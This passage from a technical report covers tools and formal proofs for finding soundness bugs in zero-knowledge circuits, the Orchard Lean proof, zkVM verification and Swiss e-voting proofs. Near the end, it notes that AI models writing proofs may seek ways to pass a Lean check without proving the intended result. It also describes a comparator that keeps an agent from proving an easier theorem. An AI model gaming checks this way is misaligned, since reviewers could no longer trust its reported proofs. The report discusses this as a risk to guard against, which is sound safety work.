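RISC Zero and Scroll fixed their software after someone found the bugs. The designer of a hand-written threshold circuit could also run tools that search for missing constraints before any company submits a proof. Most of these tools work only on circuits written in Circom. In *ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 70 real bugs, adding to the cases from the 2024 survey. At least one tool found the bug in 32 of the 70 cases (45.7%) when given only the faulty code, and in 11 of 56 (19.6%) when given the whole project.

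zkSecurity's *Circom-Auditor* lists the six as Circomspect, Picus, Ecne, ConsCS, CIVER and zkFuzz. They look for faults in four ways.

### Searching for patterns

Circomspect, from Trail of Bits, reads the source code without running it and warns about lines that resemble known mistakes, such as the unconstrained assignment in Tornado Cash. The factor program assigns n / a to b in the same way, so Circomspect would warn about that line.

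It could give the same warning if the next line contained the missing constraint a × b = n, because Circom programmers assign every hint this way. Pattern search therefore produces many false alarms. It also tends to miss constraints that the programmer never thought of, such as a range check on a counter, because there may be no suspicious line to match. Circomspect has some built-in rules for missing range checks, but Kolozyan and colleagues found that these do not generalize to arbitrary circuits.

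### Testing for a single output

Picus analyzes a circuit's equations and ignores its source code. A correctly run program gives one output for each input, so its equations should allow only one. Picus looks for an input with two different outputs that both satisfy the equations, which would show that the circuit is under-constrained. Ecne and ConsCS apply the same test. The method comes from *Automated Detection of Under-Constrained Circuits in Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, by Pailoor, Chen and colleagues. According to Veridise's *Zero-Knowledge Security Research*, their program QED² later became Picus.

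Their example is a decoder from Circom's standard library, which turns a number into a row of switches. With two switches numbered 0 and 1, the input 1 should turn on switch 1 and leave switch 0 off. The constraints were:

- switch 0 × (input − 0) = 0;
- switch 1 × (input − 1) = 0;
- the switches add up to 0 or 1.

For the input 1, the first constraint forces switch 0 off. The second holds whether switch 1 is on or off, because input − 1 is 0, so Picus would report the two outputs. If a threshold circuit used this decoder to select the chips to add up, the owner could leave a busy chip's switch off.

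Picus searches for such pairs with a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. Solvers are slow on equations in a prime field, so Picus first looks for variables it can prove unique without one. For example, if s = 3x² + 2 and the output is s² − 4, then x determines s and s determines the output. Picus passes only the remaining variables to the solver and uses each answer to prove more of them unique. It ends with a proof that every output is unique, a pair of conflicting outputs, or no verdict.

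### A wrapped total has only one output

The single-output test cannot show that the output is right. For example, a circuit in the field of 101 could have the single equation S = a + b and no range checks. The inputs 60 and 50 would then give 9 instead of 110, but every pair of inputs has exactly one output, so Picus would correctly report that the output is unique. The threshold circuit without its 4-bit checks would pass for the same reason, since the readings 12, 10, 9 and 86 always add up to 16.

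The test does catch some missing range checks. In the limb arithmetic for 1,000 chips, a true carry and a false one both fitted the same column sum. That gives two outputs for one input, so Picus could find the missing check on the carry. It could also find the seven-bit split that let 12 be read as 1. But a chip's reading is an input to the sum, and the test accepts any input, including readings that no real counter could produce.

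### Checking written conditions

CIVER can use that information if the designer writes it down as conditions on a component's inputs (preconditions) and outputs (postconditions). CIVER then tries to prove from the constraints that these conditions hold.

For the component that adds the readings, the precondition would be that each reading lies between 0 and 15. The proof succeeds if the 4-bit checks are in place; otherwise it fails, and a solver can give 86 as a counterexample. However, CIVER checks only the conditions it is given, so if a designer wrongly believes that a 6-bit check on d is safe and writes that bound as the condition, CIVER will confirm it.

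### Fuzzing with altered software

zkFuzz compares the constraints with the software that fills in the witness. Takahashi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ZKFUZZ*, describe the procedure. It runs the original software on an input, then runs altered copies in which random values replace some of the calculations. If an altered copy gives a different output and its values still satisfy the constraints, the circuit accepts a wrong answer.

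One fault they found was in a circuit that halves a number and rounds down. For an input x, the software computes the half y and the remainder b, and the constraints are b = x − 2y and b × (1 − b) = 0. Modulo 101, x = 7 should give y = 3 and b = 1. If an altered copy of the software sets y to 54, then b is 7 − 108 = −101, which wraps to 0, so both constraints hold and the circuit would accept 54 as half of 7.

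Random changes would rarely succeed in a field with a 77-digit prime, so zkFuzz guides its search. It scores each altered copy by how far its values are from satisfying the equations, then combines the best ones. It also mostly picks numbers near where programmers make mistakes. About half are between 0 and 10, about half are within 100 of the prime, where they act as small negative numbers, and 1% come from the rest of the field.

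The method also catches rules that exist only in the software. Takahashi and colleagues found a payment circuit that subtracted a transfer from the sender's balance. An `assert` statement stopped the software if the balance was too small, but no constraint enforced this check. In the field of 101, a sender with 5 coins could send 12 and be left with 94. Each input has one output, so this circuit would pass the single-output test. zkFuzz removes the assertions from its altered copies, so it found that the constraints accept a payment the original software refuses. Faults of this kind made up 55% of the bugs in their test.

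If the software and the constraints omit the same rule, though, zkFuzz finds no difference between them and reports nothing. A threshold circuit without 4-bit checks accepts 86, and its software adds 86 like any other number. The designer can help by adding an assertion to the software that each reading lies between 0 and 15. The software then stops at 86 while the constraints still accept it, so zkFuzz can find the difference. The assertion records the designer's intent for the fuzzer, but it cannot replace a constraint.

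### What the evaluation found

Kolozyan and colleagues ran the six programs in two modes. In isolated mode, each program received the faulty code in a minimal wrapper. In project mode, it received the original codebase, which still compiled for only 56 of the 70 bugs. Each run had a 600-second limit. The researchers used only settings that need no written conditions, and counted a bug as found only if the program's report matched the known fault.

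| Cause of the fault | Found in isolated code | Found in whole projects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraints on inputs | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Logic wrongly translated into equations | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Unsafe reuse of a sound component | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Assigned but not constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Field arithmetic | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Specification wrongly implemented | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
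| Other programming errors | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 32 of 70 | 11 of 56 |

For values assigned but not constrained, the paper's text gives the project figure as 20%, but its table lists two of five, or 40%. The table's column adds up to 11 only if that entry is two.

The drop from 45.7% to 19.6% overstates the effect of project size, because the two figures cover different sets of bugs. Of the 56 bugs tested both in isolation and in their projects, the programs found 6 in both modes and 14 only in isolation. They therefore found 36% of these bugs in isolation, compared with 19.6% in the projects. The other 14 bugs, whose projects no longer compiled, were unusually easy, since the programs had found 12 of them in isolation.

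Many runs ended without a verdict. CIVER found 20 of the 70 isolated bugs, but it stopped with an error on 26 others and ran out of time on 14. Takahashi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a circuit is under-constrained is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every circuit and some timeouts are unavoidable. Circomspect never ran out of time, but it found only one bug.

The evaluation did not measure false positives, which are warnings about correct code, so even a useless tool that warned about every line would have found all 70 bugs. Kolozyan and colleagues say only that when they ran the tools on real code, Ecne and Circomspect gave many more false positives than the others.

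### Why the tools' own results look better

Pailoor and colleagues report that QED² solved 70% of 163 circuits from Circom's standard library. The solved circuits include those it proved to have unique outputs, so this figure does not measure how many bugs it catches. QED² also found eight previously unknown vulnerabilities.

zkFuzz's own result is even more impressive. On 452 real circuits it found 85 of 88 bugs without a false alarm. But the 88 are the bugs that at least one of the tested programs found, so a bug that all of them missed does not count against any of them. By that rule, the 38 bugs that every program missed in the 2026 evaluation would drop out, and the six together would score 32 out of 32. The new discoveries are better evidence for zkFuzz. Of its 85 bugs, 59 were previously unknown, and developers confirmed 39 of those.

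Circomspect's results differ most. It found 63 of 88 bugs in one test and 1 of 70 in the other. Takahashi and colleagues counted a bug as found if Circomspect marked the faulty circuit as unsafe, and it also marked 74 circuits without good reason. Kolozyan and colleagues required it to report the actual fault. That difference probably explains much of the gap. One would still expect Circomspect to find more than one of the 70 bugs, since six of them were values assigned but not constrained.

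Circuit size also affected the results. In the zkFuzz test, Picus found 22 or 23 bugs, depending on its solver, all in circuits with fewer than 100 constraints, and none of the 30 bugs in larger circuits. That test also gave each program up to two hours, not ten minutes. The extra time probably helped the solvers more than zkFuzz, whose best version found over 90% of its bugs within 100 seconds.

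One of the 2026 evaluators, Stefanos Chaliasos, works at zkSecurity, which sells an AI auditor that competes with these programs. The team has published its data and test software, so others can repeat the runs.

### The case of a small threshold circuit

The four-chip circuit with 4-bit counters has about 30 constraints, so the isolated results are the better guide to it. Even in those tests, the programs found fewer than half of the missing input constraints. They found two of the four field-arithmetic bugs, but with so few bugs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

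Judging by how the four methods work, they should do as follows on a threshold circuit:

| Fault | Pattern search | Single-output test | Written conditions | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S assigned but not tied to the counters | warns | finds it | finds it | finds it |
| No range check on a carry | warns, as for any hint | finds it | finds it | may find it |
| No range check on a counter | usually silent | passes it | finds it if the designer wrote the range | finds it if the software asserts the range |
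| Honest total wraps in a small field | silent | passes it | finds it if the designer wrote the right bound | almost never finds it |

A designer who wrote conditions and assertions could do better than 45.7% on this part of the circuit, because the evaluation gave the programs no written conditions. False alarms would be a minor problem, since somebody could read every warning about so few lines.

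But the circuit stays small only while there are few chips. Range checks for 1,000 chips with 64-bit counters take 64,000 constraints, which puts the circuit in the largest class of the zkFuzz test, where zkFuzz found three or four of six bugs and Picus found none. The designer could run the programs on a four-chip version, but whether a total can wrap depends on the number of chips, so finding no bug with four chips does not rule one out with 1,000. Shrinking the prime has the same problem, because wrapping also depends on the prime. Takahashi and colleagues point out that 2 + 3 is zero in the field of 5 but not in the field of 7.

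A fuzzer would also be unlikely to find the BabyBear example, in which the sum of 1,000 honest readings wrapped. The readings must average just over 2 million units for that to happen. zkFuzz usually picks values that are either 10 or below, which give a tiny total, or close to the prime, which the 22-bit checks reject. Checking the no-wrap condition by hand takes one line of arithmetic and covers every set of readings.

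Hashes and signatures make up most of the circuit, and for those parts a designer should probably expect results closer to the whole-project ones. The choice of circuit language also matters, because none of the six programs can read circuits written for Halo 2, such as Orchard's. A regulator that wanted the best support from existing tools would have its circuit written in Circom.

### What practitioners believe the tools cover

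Kolozyan and colleagues also surveyed people who build or audit zero-knowledge systems. They contacted 200, mostly through personal channels, and 48 replied (36 developers and 12 auditors). They asked respondents whether each type of fault is hard to detect by hand and whether tools, including AI models, cover it adequately. The cases in the last column come from earlier sections.

| Type of fault | Hard to detect by hand | Covered by tools | A similar case |
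|---|---|---|---|
| Under-constrained circuits | 72% | 70% | Orchard |
| Arithmetic | 44% | 78% | Binance's packed totals |
| Circuit enforces a different rule from the intended one | 53% | 30% | the payment circuit above |
| Proof system | 60% | 15% | Dusk |
| Verifier's random challenge | 44% | 25% | Jellyfish |
| Misuse of cryptographic components | 33% | 12% | StealthDrop |
| Integration with other software | 26% | 5% | Liquid, Aztec Connect |

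The respondents' confidence about arithmetic and under-constrained circuits seems too high. The six programs found one of four arithmetic faults in whole projects and about a fifth of all the faults. Nearly all the faults in the 2024 survey left circuits under-constrained. The respondents may also have had AI models in mind, which the evaluation did not test. Their low figure for integration fits events better, since the thefts from Liquid and Aztec Connect happened in software around the proof.

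Most of the work is still manual. 79% of developers and 83% of auditors routinely read code by hand. The specialised tools take a lot of effort to start using, according to 57% of developers and 45% of auditors. With only 12 auditors, one answer moves their figures by about eight points.

AI chat models are the most widely used tools among both developers (85%) and auditors (83%). Respondents valued them most for confirming suspected faults and reading ordinary application code, and trusted them much less to find faults in circuits. Still, over 80% of each group expect AI auditing to outperform three quarters of security researchers within three years.

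### AI auditors

The discovery of the Orchard flaw shows that an AI model guided by an expert can find a missing constraint that years of audits overlooked. Most of the other evidence comes from companies that sell AI auditors or use their own.

zkSecurity began with an experimental program for Circom called SnarkSentinel, which it launched in February 2026 as zkao, according to zkSecurity's *Bug Hunt*. In July, Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 1*, described seven faults that their AI systems had found in CIRCL, a cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare has fixed all seven. Two of them involved numbers too large for the type that held them. In one, the code computed powers in a format that is exact only up to 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵. With 100 people sharing a key, it could need 100²⁶ and would silently round it, so some of them received wrong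 shares.

The AI models judged severity poorly, agreeing with Cloudflare in two of the seven cases. They rated four faults too high and one too low. The one they underrated was a missing check in signature verification, which they rated medium and Cloudflare rated high. The models also produced many other candidate findings, and people at zkSecurity had to confirm each one before reporting it.

Axiom, the company behind OpenVM, built an AI auditor to search its own zkVM for soundness faults, then tried it on Starknet's proof system, which protects about $400 million of users' assets. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) reports that the auditor found a soundness fault from a general prompt and confirmed it by forging a proof. A forged proof that the real verifier accepts is much stronger evidence than a warning because anyone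 can check it. zkSecurity's auditor found the pairing fault in OpenVM, though it is unclear whether Axiom's auditor was already running on that code.

These reports show that AI auditors can find serious faults, because the maintainers or a working forgery confirmed the faults. They do not show how many faults the auditors miss, because companies choose which successes to publish. To measure that, someone has to run an auditor on code with known faults.

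zkSecurity did this with its Circom auditing instructions, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same 70 bugs. It deleted each project's edit history, which would have revealed the fix, and cut off web access. But the bugs came from public audit reports and disclosures, some of them years old, so the models may have seen descriptions of them in training. A high score on such bugs would therefore say less about a newly written threshold circuit. A fairer test would plant new faults in a circuit that nobody has published.

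Researchers have also begun to combine the methods. *ZKCRAFT* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest which alterations a fuzzer should try, and a mathematical check to confirm each fault. So far, only its developers have reported results.

zkSecurity's *zkao* calls human audits "the gold standard" and offers its AI auditor as a way to keep checking code afterwards. A regulator would have particular reason to keep checking, because it would have to give the circuit to the companies that make the proofs, and they could also run every new AI model on it. Hornby found the Orchard flaw the day after a new model came out.

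## Machine-checked proofs: Orchard in Lean, and zkVMs

With each new AI model, thieves and auditors may find a fault that earlier searches missed. A mathematical proof that a circuit is sound would end the search for such faults in that circuit, because it covers every witness, including those nobody has thought to try. In the post that disclosed Orchard's missing constraint, Wilcox and colleagues also announced a project to prove the circuit sound. Within six weeks, another group had a first version of such a proof.

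### The audit after the repair

zkSecurity wrote that version during an audit that began on 8 June 2026, five days after the corrected circuit took effect. The audit lasted one week, with two consultants, and the client was the Tachyon Foundation, which works on Zcash. The consultants concentrated on the Orchard circuit and on the Halo 2 gadgets (reusable circuit parts) that it uses. They also reviewed the verifier and the code that handles keys, addresses and public values. A week was short for so much code, so they gave priority to the likeliest sources of soundness faults and warned that a lack of findings in one area does not mean that the area is free of faults.

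At the client's request, the Orchard audit excluded gadgets that Orchard does not use, including the one for SHA-256, a very common hash function. zkSecurity states that this gadget has serious soundness faults. A designer building a threshold circuit from the same library might well want it, since SHA-256 is an obvious choice for hashing a chip's signed message, and the audit would offer no protection.

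The consultants found nothing that affected the security of Orchard itself. They reported four lesser problems:

| Problem | Severity | Effect on Orchard |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of an empty message has a free output | medium | none, since Orchard never hashes an empty message |
| Two multiplications that seem to share a secret number can use different ones | low | none, since Orchard does not need them to match |
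| Signing software does not check that the encrypted copy of a payment matches the payment | low | a recipient might be unable to find the money |
| A low-level verifier function accepts extra bytes after a proof | informational | other code normally checks the length |

The second problem resembles Orchard's original fault. A programmer passes one number to two multiplications and expects both to use it, but the circuit gives each its own copy. In the consultants' test, the verifier accepted a proof that used 5 in one multiplication and 11 in the other. The fourth problem would matter to a regulator that recognised resubmitted proofs by comparing their bytes, because an old proof with one byte added would look new.

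### How a proof in Clean works

The consultants spent a substantial part of the week on a formal proof in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a precise language. Its small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The consultants used Clean, a Lean library for circuits that Dell'Immagine, Ochoa and Mitscha-Baude introduced in 2025. In Clean, the programmer writes a circuit and a specification of what the circuit should establish, then proves two theorems that connect them.

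Mitscha-Baude (2026), in *Clean*, gives the example of a circuit that tests whether a number x is zero. The prover supplies a hint z, and the circuit has two equations:

- b = 1 − x × z;
- b × x = 0.

The specification is that b is 1 if x is 0, and 0 otherwise.

The soundness theorem states that any x, z and b that satisfy the equations also meet the specification, whatever z the prover chose. If x is 0, the first equation gives b = 1. If x is nonzero, the second forces b to be 0. The completeness theorem states that the honest software's hint always satisfies the equations. In the field of 101 elements, for example, x = 5 and z = 81 give b = 0, because 5 × 81 = 405, which wraps to 1.

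If the programmer forgets the second equation, x = 5 and z = 0 give b = 1. The soundness theorem is therefore false, and the programmer gets stuck trying to prove it for nonzero x.

Coglio and colleagues express the same idea with sets. Let R be the set of values that satisfy the constraints and S the set that the specification allows. Soundness means that R lies inside S, and completeness means that S lies inside R. They point out that soundness alone can be worthless, because a circuit that no values satisfy is trivially sound. Mitscha-Baude demonstrates this by building such a circuit in Clean, and Lean accepts its soundness proof.

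zkSecurity proved both theorems for the whole Orchard circuit, including every gadget it depends on. By the soundness theorem, whenever a witness satisfies the constraints, the payment follows the rules, for example by having the right nullifier for the note. This theorem would have been false for the circuit before the repair. In the toy version of the multiplication, the false key 21 with the point 58 in the loop would have been a counterexample.

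Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof. The Orchard proof has no such gaps, but it rests on one axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The axiom gives the number of points on Pallas, the elliptic curve that Orchard uses. The risk is low because anyone can recompute the number with standard mathematical software.

### A proof about a translated circuit

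Orchard's circuit is written in Rust, which Lean cannot read, so the consultants had AI models translate it into Clean by following the source code. zkSecurity acknowledges that no mechanical link connects the translation to the original, so the proof could be about a different circuit from the one Orchard runs. It also acknowledges that people did not write or review all the specifications for the gadgets inside the circuit, though the consultants reviewed and helped to write the one for the whole circuit.

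The empty-message problem shows how a proof can miss a fault for these reasons. Orchard's hash function, Sinsemilla, starts from a fixed point Q on the curve and changes it for each piece of the message, so the hash of an empty message should be Q. The circuit fixes the output's first coordinate at the start, but it constrains the second only in the loop that processes the pieces. With no pieces, the loop never runs, and the prover can choose the second coordinate. In the consultants' test, the circuit returned −Q, the point opposite Q.

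The theorem "for every message, the circuit's output is the correct hash" is therefore false. The AI models' translation allowed only messages of n + 1 pieces, where n is 0 or more. This excludes the empty message, so the restricted theorem is true and Lean accepted the proof. The restriction did no harm here because Orchard never hashes an empty message, and zkSecurity's AI auditor had flagged the fault separately.

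The same restriction in a threshold circuit could hide a serious flaw. If the designer forgot the 4-bit checks on the counters, an AI model might write the soundness theorem for "any four readings from 0 to 15". The theorem would be true and its proof complete, but the theorem would not cover an owner who enters 86. A reviewer can catch this only by comparing the inputs the theorem allows with those a dishonest prover can supply.

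Despite these limits, zkSecurity believes its process would have exposed any soundness gap in the whole circuit "with very high probability". That seems plausible for a mistake in the logic, because a faithful translation would copy the mistake and the proof would fail. It seems less certain for a missing copy constraint such as Orchard's original fault. Halo 2 puts the loop's point in a new cell in every row, while a circuit in Clean is a plain list of variables and equations. A translator who wrote g wherever the loop needs the point would have removed the fault from the Clean version without noticing. The AI models had strong instructions to follow the source, but nothing enforced those instructions.

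### Work since July

Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) had already introduced Halva, a tool that extracts constraints from the software that generates a Halo 2 circuit, so nobody has to translate them by hand. Nethermind used it on Scroll's circuit for the Keccak hash function and found a critical bug. A grant proposal to the Zcash community, *Formal Verification of Zcash's Halo 2 Proof System and Orchard Protocol*, would use Halva to extract Orchard's constraints.

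zkSecurity is working with the Tachyon Foundation to lift both limits, with a circuit that a program checks against the Halo 2 constraints and specifications that people review at every level. On 7 July the developers in the foundation's Project Tachyon outlined their progress towards a proof for the new Ironwood pool. Wilcox called them "on the verge of producing a mathematical proof", according to The Block's report that day, that Zcash had no undetectable counterfeiting bugs. That is a bigger claim than a circuit proof can support, because a fault in the verifier could also let someone counterfeit coins.

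A formal verification of Ironwood evidently existed by September, because zkSecurity's *Audit Reports* include one from 4 September called *Adversarial Testing of the Ironwood Formal Verification*. The empty-message case suggests that a tester would look for a theorem that proves less than its name implies.

The developers told The Block that AI had cut years of work to weeks. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* gives a more specific estimate. Succinct, the company that makes SP1, had AI agents formalise a cryptography paper in Lean. People spent roughly one to two times as long on this as on writing the paper, while about ten times is common. Most of their time went into the definitions and theorem statements, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds. AI has saved a great deal of work on proofs, but people still have to check what is being proved.

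### What people have verified in zkVMs

A regulator that used a zkVM would depend on a far larger circuit than Orchard's, but many users share it, so one proof would benefit all of them. Kolozyan and colleagues break the soundness of a zkVM into three parts:

- any witness that satisfies the constraints corresponds to a correct run of the processor;
- the proof system lets nobody forge a proof without such a witness;
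- the verifier program rejects every invalid proof.

The software that fills in the witness needs no proof for this purpose, because a dishonest prover would replace it anyway.

Most of the work so far concerns the first part. In the table, "single output" is the property that Picus tests.

| System | What a machine has checked | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero | selected instruction circuits in Lean; single outputs for its Keccak circuit and others | whether each single output is the right one |
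| SP1 | the constraints for its instructions | the proof system and the verifier |
| OpenVM | the constraints for its basic 32-bit instructions, Keccak and SHA-2 | the links between tables, the proof system and the verifier |
| ZKsync Airbender | single outputs for 21 of 26 circuits | the other five, and whether the outputs are right |
| ZKsync Era's verifier | that the program matches a written specification | whether the specification rejects all false proofs |

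RISC Zero's case shows the limits of verifying only selected components. Nethermind's *Towards formal verification of the first RISC-V zkVM* (2025) announced the Lean proofs of some components in February. Three months later, Hochrainer reported the fault that let a prover pass off one register as another. RISC Zero now runs Picus automatically as its code changes.

Nethermind built a program that extracts the constraints of all but two of the zkVM SP1's tables into Lean. Later proofs for a new version, SP1 Hypercube, also used extraction, and in its latest work Succinct writes the extracted constraints in Clean.

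Airbender is the zkVM of ZKsync, an Ethereum rollup made by Matter Labs. Three analysts from the security firm Veridise examined Airbender between February and April 2026. Veridise's *Proving the Absence of Soundness Bugs in ZKsync Airbender* (2026) describes how they used Picus to look for second outputs for the same input, fuzzing to look for wrong outputs, and manual review to check the verifier, where they found flaws. In all, they found three critical soundness bugs, which the developers have fixed.

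ZKsync's older system, Era, has the most ambitious proof about a verifier. Nethermind's *We Verified the Verifier* (2025) reports the first formal proof, for a live system, of the "honesty" of the program that checks ZKsync's proofs on Ethereum. According to Kolozyan and colleagues, the result shows only that the program does what its specification requires, and nobody has verified that the specification is sound. If the specification had required the verifier to accept selector values from the prover, as Dusk's verifier did, a program that followed it exactly would have had the same fault.

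#### Links between tables

A zkVM's circuit consists of many tables, such as one for addition and one for memory, and the prover must show that they describe the same run. Clean handles this with channels. One table sends a message, another receives it, and the proof system must ensure that every message received was also sent.

Mitscha-Baude's example is a table that adds two bytes, with the equation x + y = z + 256 × carry. For 200 + 100, the correct result is z = 44 with a carry of 1. Without a limit on z, a prover could also answer z = 300 with a carry of 0. The table therefore receives z from a channel that carries only numbers from 0 to 255. The proof for the addition table may assume that z is in that range, but whoever writes the sending table must prove it. The field's prime must also be above 511, or values could wrap around and satisfy the equation with a wrong sum.

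Combining the tables in Clean turns these local assumptions into a theorem that assumes only that all messages match. A message can't justify itself circularly, because Clean either makes the programmer add the tables in order or, for the processor's state, starts the chain from the public starting point. OpenVM's proofs for its basic instructions instead assume that the method linking its tables is sound. Pico's timestamp fault, which let the memory check wrap, was in this kind of link, so proving each instruction separately would probably not have caught it.

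The scaling-factor fault was in OpenVM's pairing library, outside the circuit, so even a flawless proof of every OpenVM circuit would not have prevented it. The formal proofs also don't cover the proof system or its verifiers. Two consultants spent four weeks auditing these for version 2.0, according to zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026).

#### Extraction and a fixed theorem

The OpenVM work on hash functions avoids both weaknesses of the first Orchard proof. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) describes how Sun's company, Axiom, used a program to extract the constraints from the Rust code. The specifications came from the published standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and people checked the Lean versions against the text. An AI agent then wrote the proofs, and a separate program, the comparator, checked that the agent had proved the theorem it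 was given and not an easier one. The agent controlled neither the circuit nor the theorem, so it could not have excluded the empty message on its own.

Each theorem states that if the constraints hold, the result is the hash defined in the standard. A regulator whose chips used SHA-256 could reuse that specification even if its circuit came from elsewhere.

Kolozyan and colleagues conclude that no zkVM has an end-to-end formal proof. They also note that proofs need upkeep, since some zkVMs have several releases a year and several of the published proofs cover code that is already obsolete. A threshold circuit would change far less often, perhaps only when the law or the chips changed.

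### The theorem a threshold circuit would need

The public values are the limit T, the period t and the keys K₁ to K_N of the registered chips. The witness contains a counter cᵢ and a signature σᵢ for each chip, and all the bits and limbs. The constraints hold between field elements, so we write int(x) for the whole number from 0 to p − 1 that a field element x represents.

Suppose the counters have 64 bits and count millions of operations. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is then 10²⁰ units, which is below 2⁶⁷. The soundness theorem would be:

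**For every T below 2⁶⁷, every period t, every list of at most 2²⁰ different keys, and every witness that satisfies the constraints:**

1. int(cᵢ) is below 2⁶⁴ for every chip i;
2. σᵢ is a valid signature under Kᵢ on a message that contains t and int(cᵢ), for every chip i;
3. int(c₁) + int(c₂) + … + int(c_N) ≤ T, with ordinary addition.

The proof would follow the structure of the circuit. The byte checks establish the first conclusion. The hash and signature gadgets establish the second, provided that the hashed bytes and the counter bytes are the same variables. The third follows from the no-wrap condition, which holds easily in BN254 because the counters total less than 2⁸⁴ and d is below 2⁶⁷.

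The same proof would fail at this step in the BabyBear field without limbs. The thousand honest readings are a counterexample, because their sum wrapped to under a third of the true total.

A small change in the third conclusion would ruin the theorem. Suppose its author wrote int(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) ≤ T, with the addition inside the brackets. The sum would then be a field sum, which can wrap. Take eight chips with 4-bit counters in the field of 101, a limit of 20, and 5-bit checks on both the sum and d. If every chip reports 14, the true total is 112:

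| Statement | Value for these readings | Can anyone prove it for this circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| int(c₁ + … + c₈) ≤ 20 | 112 wraps to 11 | yes |
| int(c₁) + … + int(c₈) ≤ 20 | 112 | no, it is false |

Lean's kernel would accept a proof of the first statement, and the circuit would accept a company at more than five times the limit.

A theorem can also be true because it assumes too much. "If the total cannot wrap, then it is at most T" holds in every field, but it does not cover a circuit whose total can wrap. The theorem should therefore state the actual prime and the largest permitted values of N and T, so that the author has to prove the total cannot wrap.

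The conclusions must also be about the counters and signatures in the witness. Proving that suitable ones exist is not enough, because each chip's key could sign a counter of zero. A set of valid signatures with a total under the limit therefore always exists, but the company does not have it. Clean's theorem for a system of tables is stated only in terms of public values, so a designer who used it here would need to strengthen it. The proof system must likewise guarantee that the prover knew the witness, a property called knowledge soundness.

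The completeness theorem would state that for any counters with valid signatures and a total of at most T, some witness satisfies the constraints. Without it, a mistake that made the constraints impossible to satisfy would leave the soundness theorem true, and the regulator would discover the mistake only when an honest company could not produce a proof.

### What the trusted base would still contain

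The trusted base is everything that a formal proof assumes without proving. With both theorems proved, a regulator would still rely on the following:

| Assumption | A fault that the proof would not catch |
|---|---|
| the theorem states what the law requires | a sum that wraps inside the brackets |
| the circuit in Lean is the deployed one | a translation that repairs a missing constraint |
| the verifying key belongs to that circuit | a retired key, as in Aztec 2.0 |
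| the proof system and verifier are sound | values taken from the prover, as in Dusk |
| nobody can forge a signature or find two messages with one hash | a reading that no chip signed |
| the regulator's software supplies the right public values and checks every proof | a skipped check, as in Liquid |
| Lean's kernel and the axioms are correct | a false theorem with an accepted proof |
| the chips count correctly and the register lists them all | a forged counter or an undeclared chip |

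No computer can check the first assumption, because the law is not written in Lean. Succinct makes the same point about cryptography papers. People have to compare the formal statement with its intended meaning. This is easy for a theorem of a few lines, but for a full cryptographic protocol they may have to read a thousand lines of Lean. The threshold theorem above is short, but a reviewer would also have to read the definitions it uses for the hash, the signature scheme and the message format.

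Extraction narrows the gap between the Lean circuit and the deployed one, but the extraction program must then be trusted too. The verifier is harder to handle because it is an ordinary program, not a list of equations. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a way to translate production Rust code into Lean, where AI systems prove that it meets a cryptographic specification. According to Kolozyan and colleagues, however, such translators handle only part of the Rust language and treat many of the features that make cryptographic code fast as opaque.

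A translator can accept code and still lose its meaning, and Symbolic Software (2026) claims that hax, a translator made by Cryspen, does this. In its example, a signing program keeps trying until a candidate passes a size check, because releasing one that fails would leak the secret key. The translated loop has no behaviour that a proof could use. If a programmer reversed the loop's condition, the program would return the first bad candidate, but the translation would have the same structure. Symbolic Software is a critic of the tool, and its example concerns one kind of loop. A regulator could test for this weakness by putting a deliberate fault into the verifier and checking that the formal proof then fails.

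Lean is probably the safest item in the table, though it isn't perfect. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a soundness bug in the kernel, which Lean's developers explained in August. The post treats a Lean check as important evidence but recommends further tests whenever an AI model wrote the code, since AI models may look for ways to pass the check without proving the intended result. In many cases nobody has yet run those tests systematically, including for OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code.

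## What an enforcement body could rely on

Even a regulator using a machine-checked circuit still has to trust chips, people and ordinary software, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give an accepted proof. No government has had to decide this for compute, though Switzerland has for votes.

### Switzerland's electronic voting

Switzerland has run trials of electronic voting since 2004, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery. Swiss Post and the company Scytl developed a system for wider use, in which a series of servers shuffles the encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each server publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it changed only the order of the votes.

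*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 12 March 2019) showed that an authority could alter votes and still produce a shuffle proof that passed verification. The proofs relied on commitments like Liquid's, which are safe only while nobody knows the number that relates the two public values. In the toy version, 7v + 3r modulo 101, that number is 36, because 36 × 3 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Anyone who knows it can add 1 to v, subtract 36 from r, and leave the commitment unchanged.

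Cryptographers call such a number a trapdoor, and the Swiss software generated its public values in a way that let an authority know the trapdoor. A server normally has to commit to its shuffle before it learns the verifier's random challenge. A server with the trapdoor could change its commitments after seeing the challenge. The usual remedy is to derive the public values from a hash of some public text, so that nobody can know how they relate.

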